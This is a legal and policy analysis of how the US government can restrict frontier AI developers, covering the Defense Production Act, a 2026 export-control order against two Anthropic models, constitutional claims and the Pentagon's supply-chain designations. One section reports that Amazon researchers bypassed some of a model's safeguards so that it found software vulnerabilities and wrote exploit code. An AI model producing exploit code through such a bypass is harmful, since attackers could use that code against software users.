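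Anyone who willfully disobeys a priority or allocation order can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both. The fine is small for a company, but its managers could go to prison. The maximum fine for withholding information is also $10,000, which the House bill would raise to $100,000. The government can also seek an injunction, and a company that defied one would be in contempt of court. Bullock expected Anthropic to comply with a formal order under protest and immediately ask a court to suspend it.

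A company that obeys an order under the Act is not liable for damages or penalties that result from complying, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A cloud company could therefore safely obey an order to cut off a developer, as it could under IEEPA. This protection is among the few of the Act's provisions that do not expire, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

Most court cases about the DPA arose after a company had complied and someone had lost money. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), the Fifth Circuit overturned an award of more than $20 million to an airline whose jets the manufacturer had delivered late during the Vietnam War. It held that officials could ask for military priority informally, without issuing a written order each time, and that the manufacturer could be excused for the resulting delays. The decision helps the government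 argue for a broad reading of the priority power, but the manufacturer in that case had wanted to cooperate.

Later cases show the limits of the protection. Chemical companies that had made the herbicide Agent Orange under compulsory contracts settled veterans' claims and then asked the government to reimburse them. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court refused, because the Act gives a company a defense against lawsuits but does not promise to reimburse it. After President Trump invoked the Act for meat-processing plants in 2020, Tyson Foods argued that it had kept its plants open under federal direction, and that workers' families therefore had to sue it in federal court. Two appeals courts disagreed, finding that officials had encouraged, but not ordered, the company to stay open. A developer that stops a project after a phone call from the White House should therefore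 ask for a written order, to secure the protection and to have something definite to challenge.

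## Export controls and the 18-day shutdown of two Anthropic models

The US government has come closest to halting a frontier model through export-control law. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, and Commerce withdrew the order 18 days later, before any court had ruled on it. Commerce acted under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which, unlike the Defense Production Act (DPA), has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. Commerce could therefore issue a similar order at any time.

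### From the first letter to the withdrawal

Anthropic had released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Lutnick wrote that, "until further notice", the company needed a licence to export or transfer the models to any country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he gave no reasons but threatened civil and criminal penalties. Under ECRA, a willful violation can bring a $1 million fine and, for an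 individual, 20 years in prison.

Under ECRA's definitions in the U.S. Code's *Title 50* (2021), a foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. The order therefore covered a French engineer in San Francisco on a temporary visa, even if she worked for Anthropic, but not her colleague with a green card. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so the order also shut out Americans, although it formally required licences only for foreigners. HSF Kramer notes that the company has since changed its privacy policy to say it may collect users' citizenship. If Anthropic can tell which users a similar order covers, that order would do less damage to its American business.

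On June 26, Lutnick lifted the Mythos 5 requirement for a list of trusted organizations and their foreign employees. He also exempted Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Fable 5 stayed offline. Lutnick withdrew all the controls on June 30, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would end up in the wrong hands. Anthropic restored access the next day.

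### How dangerous was the bypass?

Both sides agree that researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, but disagree about how much it mattered.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, publicly gave the government's side. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that officials imposed export controls only after Anthropic refused their request to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

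Anthropic answered in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. According to its later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could do it.

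If that test is sound, barring foreigners from Fable 5 did little to deny them this capability. But Anthropic ran the test itself, and it covers only what Amazon reported. Officials may have worried that the same method would uncover more serious abilities, since Mythos 5 could find and exploit flaws better than all but the best human experts. The government has published no evidence of its own.

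Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the decision at a House hearing in July, saying it was based on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By Anthropic's account, researchers at that center tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Officials could still think that even strong safeguards were too weak for this model, so the researchers' view does not prove the order was baseless. But it means a court would have wanted to see the evaluation.

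### The is-informed letter

Commerce normally restricts exports by publishing rules and lists of controlled items. It can also send an is-informed letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence for a specified export. The requirement takes effect immediately and without public comment. Kessler testified that Commerce does not need approval for such letters from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

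Commerce has often sent these letters to makers of chips and chip-making equipment. They usually concern particular buyers in China, and broader public rules often follow, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The June letter instead covered every foreigner in the world.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. Each has a gap.

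#### The military-intelligence rule

Under section 744.22 of the export regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may require a licence for "specific exports" if there is an unacceptable risk that a military intelligence service will get the item. The section, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, covers the services of ten named countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

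The government can reasonably argue that such services would want Mythos 5. Russia's military intelligence agency, which the rule names, is well known for hacking. The rule also covers diversion, so the government could argue that an agent might open an account in Paris and pass the results to Moscow. But that argument would justify requiring a licence for every foreign customer of almost any useful product, and it is hard to call all exports to all foreigners "specific". Mayer Brown accepts that public reports support the finding of risk, but knows of no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on this ground.

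Applying for a licence would not have helped Anthropic much, because BIS reviews applications under this rule with a presumption of denial, and Anthropic would not have known what it had to disprove.

#### Interim controls on emerging technology

The other ground was 50 U.S.C. § 4817, which lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technology, "such as by informing a person that a license is required". Congress therefore expressly approved this kind of letter, but the text, as FindLaw reproduces it, allows such controls only on technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". That subsection requires several departments to identify the technology together, through a process that includes public notice and comment.

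In Rep. Liccardo's office's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether Commerce had followed that process for the two models. Commerce probably could not have done so in the three days after their release. It could cite a 2018 notice requesting comments on 14 broad categories of emerging technology, including AI. It could also argue that interim controls would be useless if each one had to wait for a new round of comments. The second argument has some force, but the statute requires Commerce to identify a technology before controlling it, and a request for comments on a broad category does not do that.

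Section 4817 also bars Commerce from using that section to control technology that IEEPA exempts. The Berman Amendment's exemption for informational materials therefore applies to section 4817, although export-control law otherwise has no such exemption. If a court decided that model weights were informational materials, Commerce probably could not use section 4817 to justify the letter and would have to rely on the military-intelligence rule.

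### Does a prompt export the model?

Both grounds depend on an export. ECRA defines one as sending an item out of the United States, or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. Lawyers call the second a "deemed export" because the regulations treat it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, under these rules an engineer who shows controlled chip designs to a Chinese colleague in Texas has exported them to China.

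When someone types a question into Fable 5, the text goes to Anthropic's servers and a text reply comes back, while the model itself stays on the servers. Whether Anthropic has exported anything depends on what a court thinks the user has received.

| What a foreign national receives | Is it controllable "technology"? | Has the developer exported or released it? |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Probably | Yes, if it sends them abroad or lets a foreign employee work with them |
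| A particular answer, such as attack code | Perhaps, if the information is needed to make or use a controlled item | Yes, when the user receives the answer |
| Use of the hosted model | Commerce assumed so in June | Doubtful, because the user never sees the weights or the code |

Rozenshtein considers weights the best fit for export controls. But a control on weights alone would not affect ordinary users, who never receive them.

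He also thinks some answers might count as technology, since ECRA's definition includes information "necessary" to develop or use a controlled item. An article in Just Security argues that existing law clearly covers such information, whether a person or a machine produced it. Under this theory, release is not in doubt, because the user receives the answer. The theory would support an order not to give foreigners working attack code, but it gives much less support to an order that also stopped a Canadian from asking for help with a spreadsheet. Lutnick's letter did not mention particular answers or the controlled items they might help make.

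The June order depended on Commerce's power to control access to the hosted model. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The opinions were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick sent his letter. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that Commerce lacks that power now. The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, since Congress sometimes legislates just to remove doubt.

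#### The distillation argument

Commerce's best answer is that a determined user can copy much of a model's ability without access to its weights. In distillation, a rival laboratory sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that foreign laboratories, including China's DeepSeek, have copied its models' abilities this way. On this view, letting foreigners use a model gradually transfers the technology to them.

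The Harvard Law Review responds by citing BIS's own rules. In 2016 the bureau explained that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The regulations also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can, with difficulty, work backwards from it to something like the source code. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a release of source code, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a chatbot a release of the technology behind it.

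The comparison works well for foreigners in the United States but less well for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is still an export. For them, the developer should rely on the simpler point that it sends out answers and keeps the program. It can add that distillation takes an enormous number of questions. That might justify limiting heavy users or banning accounts linked to rival laboratories, but it is a poor reason to cut off someone who asks ten questions a day.

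The export regulations do not cover software that a company has already published. According to the Harvard Law Review, Anthropic could plausibly have claimed this exception. But it would be hard to argue both that Anthropic had published the model to its users and that those users never receive it.

Commerce probably could not treat the use of a hosted model as an export under the ordinary meaning of the words. A developer might still have lost even with that argument.

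### What a developer can argue without the APA

Section 4821 of title 50 exempts actions under ECRA from the APA's judicial review provisions and most of its rule-making procedures. This gives the government a much bigger advantage than the DPA, which exempts agencies only from procedures.

The exemption removes some of a developer's most useful arguments. Anthropic could not have objected, for example, that Commerce had overlooked eight other models with the same ability, or had abandoned its own advisory opinions without explanation. Arguments of this kind helped TikTok in 2020.

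A developer can still argue that an order violates the Constitution. It can also bring an ultra vires claim, but courts set a high bar for those. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected two such claims under ECRA. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo*, a Chinese textile company challenged restrictions that Commerce had imposed over alleged forced labour. In *FedEx v. Department of Commerce*, FedEx objected to strict liability for carrying packages that broke export rules. The court required the companies to show that Commerce had plainly exceeded its power and violated a clear, specific and mandatory limit, not just that it had made an ordinary legal mistake. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared an ultra vires claim to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw in American football.

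Under that standard, a judge could believe that Commerce misread the word "release" and still refuse to strike down the letter. *Loper Bright* helps less here than in an APA case, where the court adopts the better reading.

A developer should therefore look for the firmest limits in the text. Good candidates are section 4817's requirement that the government first identify a technology and its ban on controlling exempt information. ECRA's statement of policy is a weaker candidate. Under that policy, the government should use export controls only after full consideration of the economic impact and only as far as necessary, and the system must be transparent and predictable. The June order is hard to reconcile with those aims, but a court would probably find them too general to count as specific prohibitions.

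The developer might also argue that section 4821 protects only actions taken "under" ECRA, and that an order about something other than exports is not such an action. Courts would probably resist this argument, because any plaintiff could then avoid the exemption by alleging a misreading of ECRA.

### The Legion LegalTech suit

Anthropic did not sue over the order, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, did. The San Jose, California, company makes software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases, and some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. On June 23 it asked the federal district court in Washington to set the order aside and said it would also seek a preliminary injunction, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

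Legion said that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", because a small company could not regain ground lost to competitors. The government would no doubt have answered that Legion's American competitors had lost Fable 5 too. Legion claimed that the order went beyond ECRA and IEEPA and violated the APA (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). It also relied on the Berman Amendment and the major questions doctrine (Rasser, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, 2026).

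Section 4821 would have been a direct obstacle to the APA claim. The IEEPA claim mattered only if the government turned to that statute, which Lutnick's letter did not cite. The major questions argument was stronger, though an order against one company may not count as major. Legion's best claim was probably that ECRA did not cover the use of a hosted model. But Legion's developers were in Canada, so the rules on deemed exports offered limited help. Legion would have had to show that Anthropic exported nothing when it sent answers across the border.

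The court never decided any of these issues. Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). With the order gone, a judge would probably have dismissed the case as moot anyway.

HSF Kramer suggests that Anthropic's experience shows cooperation may work better than a lawsuit. That is probably right if the goal is to get a product back quickly. But Anthropic also added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time and also refuses more harmless coding requests. It promised the government earlier access to some future models, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for government research. Some of this extended work the company was already doing, and nobody outside the talks knows which promises, if any, persuaded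 Lutnick. Still, after receiving a letter of doubtful legality, Anthropic did or promised much of what a direction order would try to compel.

Kessler seemed to see a wider use for the export controls. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next laboratory come forward under the voluntary testing framework that President Trump had set up on June 2, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models.

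### Foreign researchers and unreleased models

The June order concerned models that Anthropic had already released, but it also barred the company's foreign employees from using them, a restriction that lasted two weeks for Mythos 5. Rozenshtein pointed out that this kind of restriction could lock out some of the researchers best able to fix the problem.

An order aimed at research could have a firmer legal basis than the one Anthropic received. Customers see only a model's answers, but researchers may work with its weights and training code. Showing source code to a foreign colleague is a standard example of a deemed export. Commerce could send a laboratory an is-informed letter about an unfinished model, requiring a licence before any foreign employee opened the weights or code. The letter would fit the military-intelligence rule better if it covered only citizens of the listed countries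 and cited evidence of spying. If it covered Canadians and Britons, it would have the same weakness as the June order.

Such a letter could slow a project badly. If 60 of the 200 people on a training team were foreign nationals, the laboratory would have to shut them out that evening, and some of them might be the only people who understood a vital part of the system. The other 140 could lawfully keep working. The regulations do not cover fundamental research that scientists intend to publish, which gives universities some protection, but a company that keeps its methods secret cannot easily use that exception.

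Commerce has far less power over a laboratory that employs only citizens, permanent residents and protected refugees, because nothing is exported if the weights and code stay inside the building. ECRA lets the government control some activities of Americans even without an export, but only those involving subjects listed in the statute: nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, plants that make ingredients for chemical weapons, foreign maritime nuclear projects, and foreign military intelligence services. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021) added restrictions on supporting certain military intelligence services to Commerce's regulations.

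Officials have stretched these activity controls before. In October 2022 BIS told Americans that they needed a licence to help certain advanced chip plants in China, on the theory that the chips could contribute to weapons of mass destruction. A government lawyer might make a similar argument about a model that could help someone design a biological weapon, but the 2022 rule concerned help for identifiable plants in a foreign country. CSET's *Don't Forget the Catch-All Basics* describes a long-standing ban that also concerns support for making or using weapons of mass destruction. A company that trains a general-purpose model is not supporting a weapons programme merely because a future user might misuse the model. The case would be different if the company knew that a particular customer was building a weapon.

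Commerce could require this laboratory to get a licence before sending the weights abroad. If the courts upheld its June theory, Commerce could also require a licence before the laboratory let foreigners use the finished model. But it could not use ECRA to stop the laboratory from finishing the training run.

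## Free speech, due process and retaliation claims by AI developers

An emergency order can comply with the statute that authorizes it and still violate the Constitution. The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech or punish people for it. The Fifth Amendment requires fair procedure before the government takes away someone's liberty or property. A developer can raise claims under both amendments even in export-control cases, where Congress has barred most other claims. Anthropic raised both against the Pentagon in 2026, and two federal courts reached opposite conclusions about much the same events.

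### Code, weights and answers as speech

In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to post an encryption program online, but export rules required him to get a licence first. A Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him two to one in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999). The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to explain ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a tool for making a computer encrypt messages.

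The panel did not decide whether object code deserves the same protection. Its ruling is not binding, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges. The government then relaxed the rules. Two other appeals courts soon agreed that code can be speech. In one of those cases, *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a magazine had posted a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The magazine lost because the court held that Congress could forbid posting the program based on what it did, even if it also expressed ideas.

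Model weights are further from ordinary speech than source code is, because people don't read them to learn what the developer thinks. A developer could argue that the weights contain its editorial choices, such as the written principles that Anthropic trains Claude to follow. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a social media company expresses itself when it chooses which posts to show, and deciding how a model should answer is arguably similar. The government would reply, as in *Corley*, that it was regulating what the weights do. A court would probably give some protection to weights that a developer publishes for other researchers, but still let the government restrict dangerous uses of them.

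Developers can most easily bring free speech claims over research papers, which are plainly speech. It is less certain that the First Amendment protects a model's answers. They consist of words, and the amendment protects people who want to receive information as well as those who provide it. But at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

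### Why a permit to publish gets stricter review

Courts are most suspicious of a prior restraint, which forbids speech in advance instead of punishing the speaker afterwards. A censor who refuses permission does not have to convince a jury that anyone did wrong, and the public never learns what was suppressed. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court therefore required the censor to decide within a short, fixed time, go to court promptly, and prove that the film lacked constitutional protection.

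The *Bernstein* panel concluded that the encryption rules failed this test because officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, the process had no firm deadline, and applicants could not ask a court to review a final refusal. An executive order requiring permits for AI research papers or published code would have the same problem unless it set narrow standards and strict deadlines and provided for prompt court review. A permit rule about conduct, such as how a data centre must guard its equipment, does not need these safeguards, even if some of the companies it covers also publish research.

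The government has won a temporary prior restraint on dangerous technical information. In March 1979 Robert Warren, a federal judge in Wisconsin, barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article, based on public sources and interviews, about how a hydrogen bomb works. Eight years earlier the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren distinguished that case because the bomb article was technical, the Atomic Energy Act expressly allowed courts to stop such disclosures, and a mistake could contribute to nuclear war. The government dropped the case that September, after a newspaper printed similar information, so no appeals court ruled on Warren's decision.

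A government lawyer could cite *The Progressive* to stop publication of a paper explaining how to make a pathogen with a model's help. The case is a weak precedent for a general permit system because the government had to persuade a judge to block one article, under a statute written for nuclear secrets, and Congress has passed no similar statute for AI research.

### Defending a halt on training as a rule about conduct

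A halt order forbids a company to run certain calculations on its computers. The government would compare the order to closing a dangerous factory. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let officials close a bookshop because of prostitution on the premises. It held that the First Amendment did not apply because the offence had nothing to do with books.

The developer would answer that nobody can publish a model without training it, and that the government cannot avoid the First Amendment by regulating an earlier step. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Court struck down a tax on the paper and ink that large newspapers used. The comparison is reasonable, but newsprint has few uses besides publishing, while a company may train a model to write software or run a warehouse.

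A court could avoid choosing between these comparisons by assuming that the halt affects speech and asking whether the government has justified it. The Supreme Court did this in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), unanimously upholding a law that banned the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a restriction must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. It held that preventing China from collecting sensitive data on 170 million American users justified the law. The government also feared that China would secretly control what users saw, but the Court found that Congress would have passed the law because of the data alone.

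A 90-day halt on very large training runs would have a good chance of passing that test if the president could show that such models threatened computer networks. His position would still be weaker than the government's in the TikTok case, where the justices relied on Congress's judgment about a foreign-controlled company and stressed that their decision was narrow. A president acting alone against an American developer would have no judgment of Congress to cite.

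The president's stated reason could also decide the case. If he halted training because he considered the models' answers politically biased, he would be targeting the ideas they express. The court would then apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and the least restrictive way of serving it, and the halt would almost certainly be struck down.

Direction orders raise a compelled-speech problem, because the government may not force people to express views they reject. A developer ordered to retrain a model so that it stopped refusing certain requests could argue that the government was rewriting its speech. The government would reply that it was ordering a tool, not speech. A demand for factual test results would be easier to defend, but reporting rules can also violate the First Amendment. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit found that California had probably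 done so by making social media companies report how they defined hate speech and disinformation.

### When the hearing can come after the order

The Fifth Amendment normally entitles a company to learn what the government plans and why, and to respond, before it loses something important. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts decide how much procedure is enough by weighing the company's interest, the risk of a mistake and the value of extra safeguards against the burden on the government. These protections also apply to presidential orders. President Obama ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell wind farms near a Navy site. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that the company should have received the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it.

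In a real emergency, the government can act first and hold the hearing afterwards. *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) is a close comparison for a halt order. Congress had let inspectors immediately stop work at a mine that endangered the public, and the Supreme Court upheld that power because the statute set clear standards and gave owners a quick review. The government may also freeze a suspected terrorist group's money without warning, because the group could otherwise move it.

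A president who halted a training run without warning would need a similar reason to act within hours. A test showing that a model was already breaking into outside systems would probably be enough. If the government feared what a model might be able to do after four more months of training, it could give the developer a few days to respond. The June export-control letter is open to criticism because it gave no reasons, so Anthropic could not have answered the government's concerns even after obeying.

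Due process requires much less individual procedure for an industry-wide order than for one aimed at a single company. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could raise the taxable value of all property in Denver by 40% without giving each owner a hearing. A rule halting every training run above a stated size would be similar. An order about one company's model depends on facts about that company, and the company may be able to correct mistakes about them.

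An AI developer that wins only on procedural grounds may remain subject to the order. On August 18, 2026, the D.C. Circuit ruled that the Pentagon should have given Hesai notice and a chance to respond before listing it as a "Chinese military company". But the court sent the decision back to the Pentagon without cancelling the listing. A developer that won the same remedy against an order to halt would get a hearing while the halt continued.

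### The Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic

The contract dispute behind Hegseth's DPA threat began in the fall of 2025, in talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a military platform. Anthropic's relationship with the Pentagon had been good until then. The company had passed an 18-month security review, and in July 2025 it won an agreement worth up to $200 million. When asked to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude, Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, saying Claude was not reliable enough for either. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

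Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms on February 26, 2026, the day before Hegseth's deadline. On February 27, President Trump issued his directive to agencies, and Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and his ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. On March 3, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, which led to two lawsuits.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
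|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Conduct feared | Sabotage, malicious functions or other ways to "subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data or other ways to "manipulate" a product |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute sets out other safeguards, including a report to Congress | Required beforehand, unless an urgent national security interest justifies delay |
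| Outcome | Judge Lin ruled the designation unlawful | The D.C. Circuit upheld it, 2–1 |

Both statutes allow an exclusion only if it is necessary to protect national security and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

### Judge Lin's rulings for Anthropic

On March 26 Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the president's directive, Hegseth's contractor ban and the section 3252 designation in her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). She noted that the government had never before applied the supply chain label to an American company, and found that the measures seemed designed to punish Anthropic for criticizing the Pentagon in the press.

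Her final ruling for the US District Court for the Northern District of California on August 27 reached the same conclusion on a fuller record. Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

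The best evidence of motive came from the Pentagon's four-page justification, written by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had also been negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He wrote that the risk grew as the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On March 4, the day after the designation, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which seems inconsistent with suspecting the company of sabotage.

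The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. Lin was not persuaded, because the restrictions had been in place for two years without any recorded concern about Anthropic's trustworthiness. The government had also said in a court filing that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what its contract allowed, so she concluded that accepting the terms would not have spared the company.

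The government has more freedom to restrict speech as an employer or buyer than as a regulator of the public. Lin held that this extra freedom did not apply because permanently excluding a company from all federal work and cutting it off from military contractors goes far beyond choosing a supplier. She added that the measures would fail even if the extra freedom did apply.

On due process, Judge Lin found that the Pentagon could have avoided a basic mistake by asking Anthropic first. Michael had warned in a memo that the company could disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic presented undisputed evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the military had deployed it. The government then argued that a future model might contain hidden flaws. Because the Pentagon decides when to install new models, Lin saw no urgency that justified skipping notice.

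She also ruled that section 3252 did not cover Anthropic, because she read it as dealing with covert sabotage, not with a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. The Pentagon had stated that no less intrusive measure was available, but its records contained no discussion of alternatives. Its own rules also required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael was the under secretary for research and engineering.

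Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute supported the government in the D.C. Circuit case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he argued that in the August decision Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to change suppliers, but it does much less to explain why every civilian agency had to do so too.

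### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, which the D.C. Circuit decided on September 25, 2026. The case concerned only the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic under section 4713. Katsas found ample support for the Pentagon's fears. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also recently disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation overseas.

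Anthropic argued that the statute required hostile intent. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in the case, reports that Katsas instead read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, for good reasons or bad, so what mattered was what Anthropic did to its model.

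Judge Karen Henderson dissented on this point. She thought Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who subvert systems through deception, and she warned that the majority's reading would make any contractor willing to enforce its own usage limits a supply chain risk. Her reading fits the words around "manipulate" better, since sabotage and maliciously adding unwanted functions both involve bad intent. Katsas can answer that "extract data" need not involve malice, and that Congress wrote "any person" where the older statute says "adversary".

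Katsas accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion harmed the company, but found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints his reasoning. He noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon had still given it a contract and tried to expand the relationship. Negotiations continued even after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January, and the Pentagon acted only when Anthropic finally rejected the contract term. Katsas gave little weight to the insults in Hegseth's post and read the post as mainly about that refusal. Henderson did not reach the speech claim, because she would have ruled for Anthropic on the statute.

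The majority also rejected the due process claim, finding that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given it a fair chance to object. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on June 3, three months after making it, and that Anthropic filed a second petition against that decision. The government wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months, which weakens its case for urgency, because an agency that can wait months to remove a product can usually wait a week to hear from its maker. Anthropic raised this contradiction, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

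On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. In California the government had appealed Lin's March ruling, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit panel decided. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can continue removing Claude from its systems and keep it out of defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The September decision did not revive the president's government-wide directive or Hegseth's ban on contractors' private dealings.

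### Why the courts disagreed

The different statutes partly explain the result. A court can believe that Anthropic might "manipulate" Claude by building in refusals without believing that the company is an "adversary" planning to "subvert" military systems. The courts also reviewed different measures. Lin judged the section 3252 designation together with the president's directive and the contractor ban, which were much harder to explain as security precautions. The D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower decision about what the Pentagon and its contractors could use in Pentagon work.

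Lin and Katsas disagree more directly about motive. Amodei's statement of February 26 was both a final refusal and a public criticism, so its timing cannot show which provoked the Pentagon. Hegseth's ultimatum, issued two days earlier, supports Katsas because it made the contract term the condition. Michael's memo supports Lin because it expressly counted criticism in the press as part of the risk. The refusal and the criticism probably both mattered, which makes the burden of proof important. Lin required the government to prove that it would have acted anyway, while Katsas required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion.

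A president defending a halt order could use little of Katsas's reasoning. He upheld a buyer's refusal to deal with a supplier that had rejected its terms, but a developer with no government contract has no terms to reject. The government would need another reason, such as the developer's refusal to fix a dangerous flaw, which is the reason David Sacks gave for the June export-control order.

### A neutral order and an order against one critic

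Suppose the president halts all training runs above a stated size, and the order covers five developers, including one that has criticized him and one run by a friend of his. The critic would have a weak retaliation claim. Lin distinguished *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump* (2026), in which the Ninth Circuit upheld an executive order despite hostile remarks in the talking points issued with it. That order contained no retaliatory language and had a legitimate basis in national security, and the court found that the president would have issued it anyway.

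If the same order named only the critic, the company could challenge the government to explain why its rivals were free to continue. A president might try to avoid that challenge by setting a threshold that only one developer crosses. Judges can consider motive even when an order's wording is neutral, so the developer could use evidence of when officials chose the threshold, what they said about the company, and whether they ignored similar models. For example, Anthropic's tests of rival models could have served as evidence in a retaliation claim over the June order, even though export-control law ruled out using them in an APA claim.

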